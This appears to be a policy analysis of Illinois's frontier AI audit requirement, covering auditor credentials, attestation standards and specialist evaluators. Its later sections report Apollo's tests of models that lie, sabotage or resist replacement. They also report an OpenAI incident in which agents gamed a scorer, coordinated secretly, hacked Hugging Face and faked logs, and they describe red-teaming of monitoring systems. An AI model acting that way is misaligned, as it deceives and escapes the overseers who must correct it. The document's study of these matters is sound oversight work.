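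Anthropic (2025) said the certificate validates four main elements: policies and processes for designing and deploying AI in an ethical, secure and accountable way; testing and monitoring to verify that its systems behave as intended; appropriate information for users and others; and established roles and oversight. All four concern how the organisation works. ANSI states that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services", so Schellman's certificate does not certify any Claude model as safe.

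The public descriptions leave the certificate's exact scope unclear. Anthropic lists it among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and deals with consumer products separately. Neither the announcement nor the registry entry mentions whether the certified system includes models that Anthropic uses internally before release, a subject that an Illinois safety framework must address. Readers could check the scope in the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its online Trust Center.

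A certificate's scope is typically a short list of products and activities. A-LIGN (2025), for example, certified the software company Automation Anywhere for all the AI-based automation products it delivers to customers. The scope includes the company's own models, its AI agents, and language models it obtains from other companies through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The announcement of Anthropic's certificate describes the certification as building on the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not mention catastrophic risk. Suppose the framework promises a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask whether the company had identified this misuse as a risk, who was responsible for managing it, and whether staff had followed the company's procedure. The auditor might include the test of one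 model in the sample. But the standard would not require the auditor to determine whether Anthropic had kept every promise in its framework, and it sets no limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon.

In Google Cloud's ISO 9001 certificate, EY CertifyPoint warns that certifiers work from samples, so the certificate does not guarantee how well Google performs against the standard. Certifiers audit AI management systems under the same general rules. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, must reach a conclusion on compliance.

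The two kinds of work overlap. The Illinois auditor must assess a developer's internal controls, a term the Act does not define (DLA Piper, 2026). Under almost any definition, a certifier that has examined a developer's roles, procedures and records has relevant experience. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore reasonable evidence of competence for part of the Illinois audit, but weak evidence that a firm can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound.

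### Accreditation for laboratories that test models

Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025. They check whether the laboratory's staff can run a particular test properly, whether the method measures what it should, and whether the laboratory knows how uncertain its results are. Laboratories also commonly measure the same sample and compare results. The accreditation covers only a list of named tests.

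For AI, such a test might measure how often a model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks under stated conditions. ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to use their own methods if they have validated them, so an evaluation firm would not have to wait for an international standard test. Validation would be difficult, however. The firm would have to show that success on its tasks indicates something about real attacks, and that another competent laboratory would get a similar result from the same model. Small changes in the instructions or software tools a tester gives a model can alter its score. Developers also release new models every few months, and tasks that were hard for one generation may be too easy for the next.

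Accredited testing of AI models is probably rare in the United States, if it exists at all. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* lists programmes for organisations that certify AI management systems or people, but none for laboratories that test models. Such testing could still exist, because A2LA and other bodies also accredit laboratories, and a software laboratory could add an AI test to its list of accredited tests without a special AI programme. In his reply to Kudon, Wisor did not claim that any evaluation firm held such an accreditation.

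An accredited test would supply only some of the evidence needed for an audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous model tests are not enough on their own, because risk also depends on a company's computing hardware and decision-making. A laboratory could measure a model's hacking ability perfectly without knowing whether the developer had applied the safeguards needed for a model with that ability.

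### Personal credentials

Kudon also uses the word "credentialed", which usually describes people. A person can earn a credential by passing an exam, but a company does not become accredited by employing that person.

Personal credentials in AI auditing exist, and at least one programme is accredited. TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, offers a lead auditor qualification for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ANAB accredited the programme under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. TRECCERT was the first to gain ANAB's recognition for a personal qualification based on ISO/IEC 42001. A lead auditor runs the team that examines a company's management system, so the qualification covers the standard and how to audit against it.

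In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced a qualification called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. The exam covers the governance and risks of AI, how organisations develop and operate AI systems, and techniques for auditing them.

Both qualifications could help a firm show an Illinois court that its staff know how to audit, but they would be much less useful for showing technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which the Act also requires. Someone can understand risk registers and audit evidence without being able to tell whether a biological weapons test was too easy, or whether a model deliberately underperformed on it. Researchers who do that work generally point to their published research and earlier evaluations instead of an exam. Kudon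 was probably right that no established credential covers the whole of the Illinois audit, but he was wrong if he meant that no one holds a credential in auditing AI.

### How far Kudon's claim is true

The claim is false if it refers to certifying how companies manage AI. Accredited firms already do this work, and one of them, Schellman, has certified Anthropic, which Illinois is likely to require to hire an auditor. This evidence also counts against NetChoice's broader statement that the field has no accepted certification standards and no established oversight of auditors, at least for AI management. But Kudon spoke of auditing models, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify, so supporters would not quite rebut his claim by citing Schellman's accreditation.

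His claim may well be true of testing models, though there is less evidence for that. It would also matter less under the Illinois law, which does not require auditors to test models.

Kudon's case is strongest for audits of safeguards against catastrophic risk. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended establishing an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. The paper's contributors included people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, who would have been well placed to know of an existing programme. Brundage and colleagues also strongly favour outside audits, so their recommendation is better evidence that no programme existed than the trade associations' letters are. Desai, who runs Schellman, wrote in November that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills, but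 that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

The opponents' first premise, that no firm is accredited, therefore appears to be true of the audit that Illinois requires. No accreditation body has set up a programme for this work, so no firm has been able to apply. The lack of accredited firms is a problem for a developer that wants official assurance of an auditor's competence before hiring one, but it is very weak evidence that METR, Deloitte or a partnership between two such firms could not do the audit well.

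## The standards an auditor would apply

Accountants already have standards for checking whether an organisation has complied with a law or a policy, and these apply to almost any subject. But nobody has agreed how hard a test for dangerous capabilities must be, or how much risk is acceptable. NetChoice told Illinois legislators that no auditing standards exist for frontier model safety, which is largely right about how to judge the technical evidence but wrong about how an auditor should work.

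### Auditing standards and attestation standards

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body, writes the generally accepted auditing standards for private companies' financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for audits of listed companies. These rules cover how to plan an audit, how much evidence to gather, when to bring in a specialist and how to word the opinion. Read literally, the Illinois clause therefore refers to rules written for auditing financial statements, not AI models.

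Accountants use attestation standards for other subjects. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, these apply when an accountant reports on something that is another party's responsibility, or on that party's assertion about it. The subject need not be financial. The AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), which was replaced in 2017, lists systems and processes, such as internal control, and behaviour, such as compliance with laws. An Illinois auditor has to report on both. The current AICPA standards also include a section on compliance, which accountants apply together with the general rules, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

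In Illinois, a developer might sign a statement that it complied with Section 10 throughout 2028, and the auditor would examine whether the statement was correct. The auditor could instead conduct what CPA Academy, a training provider, calls a "direct examination", in which the accountant measures the subject against the criteria without obtaining such a statement from the company.

The American attestation standards build on an international one, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000 already provides the structure for auditing AI, and that the field needs the right content to put into it. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it benefits from the idea that auditors can start now, but it describes the standard accurately. Accountants are extending their rules to sustainability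 information in the same way. In May 2026 the Journal of Accountancy described proposed sections that would add specific requirements on that subject to the general attestation standards.

A court would probably read the Illinois clause as allowing attestation standards, since rules for checking financial statements would make little sense here. The US standards are written for licensed accountants, but the Illinois Act doesn't reserve the audits for them, and an evaluation firm could follow the same steps without issuing an accountant's report.

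### How much assurance an auditor gives

Attestation standards offer three depths of work, and the differences would matter a great deal to anyone relying on an AI audit.

According to the guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, an accountant performing an examination seeks reasonable assurance that the subject, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The accountant gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company complied "in all material respects".

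A review gives limited assurance. The accountant mainly asks questions and looks for anomalies, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a material problem. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps the parties have chosen and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion.

Suppose a developer promised to test its models before release and released twenty in a year. In an examination, the auditor might trace a large sample of the test reports back to the original data and rerun a few tests. In a review, the auditor might question the head of testing and read the summaries. Under agreed procedures, the auditor might compare the test and release dates for five models and report those dates.

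Agreed procedures would not meet the Illinois Act's requirement, because the auditor has to state whether the developer "substantially complied". An examination fits that wording best. But the Act does not specify a level of assurance, so a developer could try to buy a cheaper review and argue that it is enough.

### Suitable criteria

Every audit is an evaluation of a subject against criteria, as the audit firm Linford & Co puts it. Accountants look for four qualities in those criteria:

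- Relevant criteria bear on what the reader wants to know. A promise about a data centre's electricity use would not help someone worried about biological weapons.
- Objective criteria are free from bias. A company that picked its pass mark after seeing the test results would fail this condition.
- Measurable criteria allow different competent people to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. They can be qualitative.
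- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. A security policy that covered the theft of customer data but ignored the theft of model weights would be incomplete.

Readers must also be able to find out what the criteria were. For work on internal control over compliance, the PCAOB's *AT Section 601* calls for criteria that are "suitable and available to users". An accountant who cannot find suitable criteria should decline the work.

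Much of Section 10 of the Illinois Act easily meets these conditions. An auditor can check whether a company published a changed framework within 30 days, or a transparency report with each new model. The framework itself meets the conditions less easily.

### The developer's own framework as the criteria

The Act requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the developer writes many of the criteria for its audit and can pass by promising little. Homewood and colleagues support outside reviews but acknowledge that important commitments may be open to interpretation and set a low bar. They warn that reviewing very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

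OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic wrote in a 2025 version of its framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. An auditor could never find a breach of that sentence, because it also allows the company not to ask anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such options with conditions, so that a particular test result would oblige the company to consult an expert.

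The Illinois penalties could discourage this improvement, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The Act limits the problem somewhat by requiring every framework to address ten listed subjects and by making developers publish a justification for material changes. Customers and journalists can also criticise a weak framework.

An auditor can make a loose commitment easier to test by breaking it into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls.

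Another method is to grade a process by its maturity. For example, a company's commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities could be graded on a five-grade scale. A company at the lowest grade would make few forecasts or none. One at the third grade would consistently follow a fully described process and use the forecasts in its decisions. The company sets a target grade in advance, and the auditor checks whether the company has reached it.

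Under both methods, the developer, or a firm it hires, normally writes the controls or grades before the review and could make them easy to meet, a weakness that Homewood and colleagues do not discuss at length. If the controls or grades stay confidential, outsiders who read that the company "complied" cannot tell what it had to do. Publishing them with the audit report would largely solve this, except where the controls are sensitive.

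### What exists for frontier AI

AEF-1 is the closest thing to a working standard for specialist evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations and researchers, issued it in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent AI evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it follows the standard. It asks developers for a model as close as possible to the version they will release, and for another version without safety filters or safety training. It uses the second version to measure what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. SecureBio discloses which versions it received, and says publicly if its access was too limited to support a judgement.

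SecureBio also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. AEF-1 addresses conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and a ban on payment that depends on results.

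AEF-1 therefore supplies part of what NetChoice said was missing, an agreed account of how independent evaluators should work. It doesn't cover how to audit a company's compliance with a law, and it doesn't set a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Two other documents cover narrower parts of an audit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report their tests for chemical and biological dangers. An auditor could use it to judge whether a developer had disclosed enough about a test for readers to interpret the result. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document does not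 cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards), tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. An Illinois auditor would particularly need guidance on interpretation to decide whether a developer's public claims about risk were misleading.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. An auditor could use it to examine internal controls, such as whether someone is responsible for each risk and whether the company acts on its test results. But it does not define how much risk is acceptable or which capabilities should stop a release. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves similar decisions to the company.

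*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own group, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledged a "lack of technical standards for frontier capability evaluations", which makes it hard to compare assessors' results. A NIST testing standard would not fill this gap soon. In a 2025 outline, NIST planned a high-level framework for testing AI and did not expect to prescribe methods or technical details, because the methods were changing so fast. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, whose risks differ from those of narrower systems.

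### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for describing how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Each level includes the access of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface; some internal information; interviews with key staff | No glaring problems in that system. The auditor takes most company statements on trust. |
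| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The company's practice matches its policy in the areas sampled. A determined effort to hide something could succeed. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data and detailed records of computing use; any process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true. The auditor would detect most concealment, but perhaps not a highly sophisticated deception. |
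| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. |

The AAL names can be misleading because "limited assurance" already has a meaning in accounting. There, the assurance level describes how much work supports a conclusion about a chosen subject. The AALs also describe how much of the company the auditor sees and whether the auditor allows for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

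They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors in standardising their methods. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027, but were very uncertain. They tentatively estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

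The Illinois audit needs something close to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor cannot tell whether a company's staff do what its documents describe, which is central to a compliance audit. An AAL-2 auditor might conclude that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Auditors might have difficulty getting the access they need, because AAL-2 relies on staff interviews, which the Illinois clause does not mention.

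MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. The test ran in a protected computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The protection was incomplete, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the environment. AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, and neither published a safety score. The pilot is evidence that an evaluator can test a commercial model with secret questions, but it did not produce criteria for deciding whether the answers were safe enough.

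### Auditing two promises

Suppose a developer releases four frontier models in 2028. Its framework contains two promises: "We will test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before we release it" and "We will not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe."

To check the testing promise, the auditor first lists the year's releases, using public announcements, price lists and logs of which models customers could reach. The company's file of test reports is a poor source for this list because an untested model would not appear in it. For each of the four models, the auditor then finds the original test results, compares their dates with the release date, and checks that the company tested the same version it released.

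The auditor also has to consider whether the tests are sound. The Frontier Model Forum describes two techniques for this. In a methodology review, an assessor asks whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. In replication testing, the assessor reruns selected tests, especially those with results close to a danger threshold. Some variation between runs is normal, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

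Suppose the records are in order for three models, but the company trained the fourth further after testing it and released it without testing it again. The auditor could sign a conclusion that says, "The company tested three of its four new models before release. It modified the fourth after testing and did not repeat the tests." Those facts are clear enough for reasonable assurance, but the auditor would need technical help to decide whether the company still "substantially complied", because that depends on how much the extra training changed the model.

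Checking the promise about unreasonable risk requires different evidence. The auditor reads the framework to learn how the company decides that a risk is unreasonable, then follows one decision from beginning to end. The evidence would include the test results, the description of the safeguards, the minutes of the release meeting, any written objections from staff and the signature of the person who approved the release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a holistic review, in which the assessor asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the argument depends on unstated assumptions.

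If the auditor finds no material deviation, it might write, "The company followed its stated procedure for assessing catastrophic risk, and the evidence it considered supports its decision." The auditor could not responsibly certify that the model posed no unreasonable risk, because no agreed measure of that risk exists. It can still report a material deviation if, for example, the company's framework treats a certain test score as unacceptable without extra safeguards and the company released a model with that score and without those safeguards.

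If the framework gives neither a threshold nor a procedure, the auditor should report that it cannot determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues expect some reviewers to do this. It is unclear whether such a report would satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires a statement about substantial compliance. A developer would be wise to have an auditor check its framework for untestable promises well before 2028.

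### NetChoice's objection to vague terms

NetChoice argued that no auditor could assess a promise like this. In its testimony, it pointed out that the bill did not specify whether a 0.1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. It asked similar questions about "meaningful human oversight", such as whether a person must review every decision or only every tenth. It said that without answers, the audit would become "theater".

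The Illinois audit does not cover the ban on unreasonable risk. An auditor would therefore encounter the term "unreasonable risk" only if a developer used it in its own framework, and the developer could then define it.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk still includes the phrase "meaningful human oversight", so the phrase affects which dangers a framework must cover. An auditor can usually apply it without counting how many decisions a person reviews. For instance, a framework that ignores the risk that a model could commit a serious cyberattack on its own is deficient under any plausible reading. Harder cases will arise, such as a developer leaving out an AI agent because an employee looks at its work once a day.

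Financial auditors also apply inexact terms. They decide whether accounts are fair in all material respects, and whether a company has reasonably estimated the debts its customers will not pay. No law sets a percentage for every case. NetChoice is therefore wrong to suggest that an undefined word makes an audit meaningless.

However, financial auditors can consult decades of guidance, professional practice and court decisions when they apply such terms. Auditors of frontier AI have very little of this, so two honest and competent firms might reach different conclusions about the same developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree given the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would support NetChoice's objection much better than the wording of the Act does.

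### How far the second premise is true

Recognised standards do exist for conducting an audit, contrary to the opponents' claim that there are none. An auditor can plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion under existing attestation standards, and can use AEF-1 as a guide to independent testing. Neither was written for the Illinois audit, and the Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is badly chosen. A short state rule naming the acceptable standards and the required level of assurance would remove much of the uncertainty.

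The claim is largely true of technical criteria. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, acknowledged that frontier AI has no audit criteria that everyone accepts, and none that are detailed enough. The Illinois audit is still possible because the Act has the auditor check whether a developer kept its promises and met its legal duties, not whether its models are safe enough. But while an auditor will be able to say firmly whether a test took place, they will be able to say much less firmly whether the test was good enough to support what the developer said about it.

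## Specialist AI evaluation firms

The boutique firms that Wisor had in mind already test unreleased models, read developers' confidential records and publish their disagreements with developers' conclusions. None appears to have published an audit of whether a developer kept all the promises in its safety framework, which is a large part of what Illinois requires, though some of their recent assignments come close to parts of such an audit.

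### The main firms

METR is a nonprofit that began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent at the end of 2023. It mainly measures whether AI models can carry out long software and research tasks without human help. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. A scheming model might fail a test on purpose or switch off the software that monitors it. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

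Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It investigates incidents and builds tools for analysing the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Other firms specialise more narrowly. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability. Goodfire studies the computations inside a model, not just its answers.

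Developers have used several of these firms for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of developers' answers to safety questions, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside laboratories it worked with. OpenAI had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

### From model access to published report

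METR's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how an evaluation before release usually runs. METR, which was not paid for the work, wanted to know how well the model could do AI research, because a model that speeds up its own developer's research could make AI more dangerous faster than anyone can prepare for it (METR, 2026).

Anthropic let METR use the model through a programming interface for ten working days, with the model's written reasoning visible. It also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and let METR interview one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited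 it, and METR approved the final text.

METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic had told it and supplemented this with its own tests. This is a reasonable way to form a quick view of a model, but an auditor who had to vouch for the 212 scores would need to trace at least a sample of them back to the original test runs. The work resembles AAL-1, the level on Brundage and colleagues' proposed assurance scale at which the outsider takes most of the company's statements on trust.

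An evaluator can also run out of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, a judgment based partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

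OpenAI gives outside laboratories considerable freedom. It describes their work as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects included hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and acting independently over long periods. This freedom helps evaluators find dangers that the developer missed. An Illinois auditor has less freedom, because the auditor must answer every question in the statute.

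### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Apollo's evaluations test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. To test its tendencies, the evaluators might give a model a goal and working files showing that its developer plans to replace it, then check whether it lies, sabotages the work or tries to avoid being replaced.

In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests of six leading models. Its *Scheming research* reports that several could scheme when evaluators strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Because of the nudging, the tests do not show how often the models would scheme in ordinary use. In July 2026 Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with OpenAI's other recent models and with versions saved before release.

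Apollo and OpenAI have also studied how such behaviour changes during training. They found that models could increasingly favour what they took to be the grader's preferences over a user's instructions. They also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested.

An Illinois auditor could use results like these as evidence. If a developer's framework promised to test for sabotage before each release, Apollo's report would help show that the test had taken place and was serious.

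### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the automatic scorer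 worked.

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had encouraged the behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It published its report on 26 August.

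The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for data. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

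METR then tested whether its records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that its records captured a little over 90 percent of that activity. An auditor does something similar when checking that a company's test reports cover every model it released, so METR's staff have some practice in a basic audit technique.

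The investigation also showed that auditors should be careful about trusting logs. Agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and over 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

There were more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. This was too much for three people to read, so the team gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case of deliberate deception by its AI assistants but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It also argued that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without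 AI help, which is probably right.

METR's investigation would have been incomplete as a compliance audit. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. An Illinois auditor would have to ask whether OpenAI had identified and responded to the incident, and managed the risks of internal models, as its framework promised. METR had the access to gather facts about the agents, but it had not been asked to assess OpenAI itself.

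### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR comes closer to judging a company when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, which give Anthropic's view of how dangerous its models are. In one part of the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its automated tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

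METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

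This closely resembles one part of an Illinois audit. An auditor checking for misleading statements might well examine the same survey and find the same mistake. The auditor would then have to decide whether one wrong answer out of 16 was material, and whether the company had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. METR recommended better surveys but did not have to answer those legal questions.

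The review of the August report came closer still. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive confidential data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

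An Illinois auditor would have to go further and ask what the framework required once a model crossed the threshold, when the company had enough evidence to know it had, and whether the company then did what it had promised. A finding of "plausible" would be hard to turn into a statement on substantial compliance. METR may have been right to stop there, since its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

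METR's reviews differ greatly in depth, even when their titles are almost identical. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR states the difference clearly at the top of each review, but a reader told only that "METR reviewed the report" could easily overestimate how much it checked.

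### Tests of a company's controls

The specialists also have experience with internal controls. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

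Such work fits the White House accord well, because the accord calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's monitoring works as intended. It covers less of the Illinois requirement, under which an auditor must also find out whether senior people are responsible for the controls and have real authority over them. That requires interviews, minutes of meetings and examples of managers delaying or refusing a release, because attacking the monitoring software can't reveal who has authority.

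METR has also tried assessing several companies together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one. It assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when new models came out.

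This is probably the closest in form to a yearly audit that any specialist has done. But METR assessed risk, not whether each developer had followed its own framework.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September that evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

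Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. Apollo benefits from wider access, but the incident supports its argument, since about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

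Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, and have a workspace in its offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

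Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluation in terms close to the Illinois audit. The evaluators' tasks include assessing how a company operates and verifying that it keeps its safety commitments. The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's publications since October concern the speed of AI research at Anthropic and the risks that follow from it. If METR or Accenture later checked every promise in Anthropic's framework, that could serve as a trial run for 2028.

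OpenAI followed on 16 November with four firms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gives the subjects of the programme as a whole as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Each firm works within an agreed scope, and the scopes are narrower than a whole company:

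- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
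- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' alignment in the later stage of training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.
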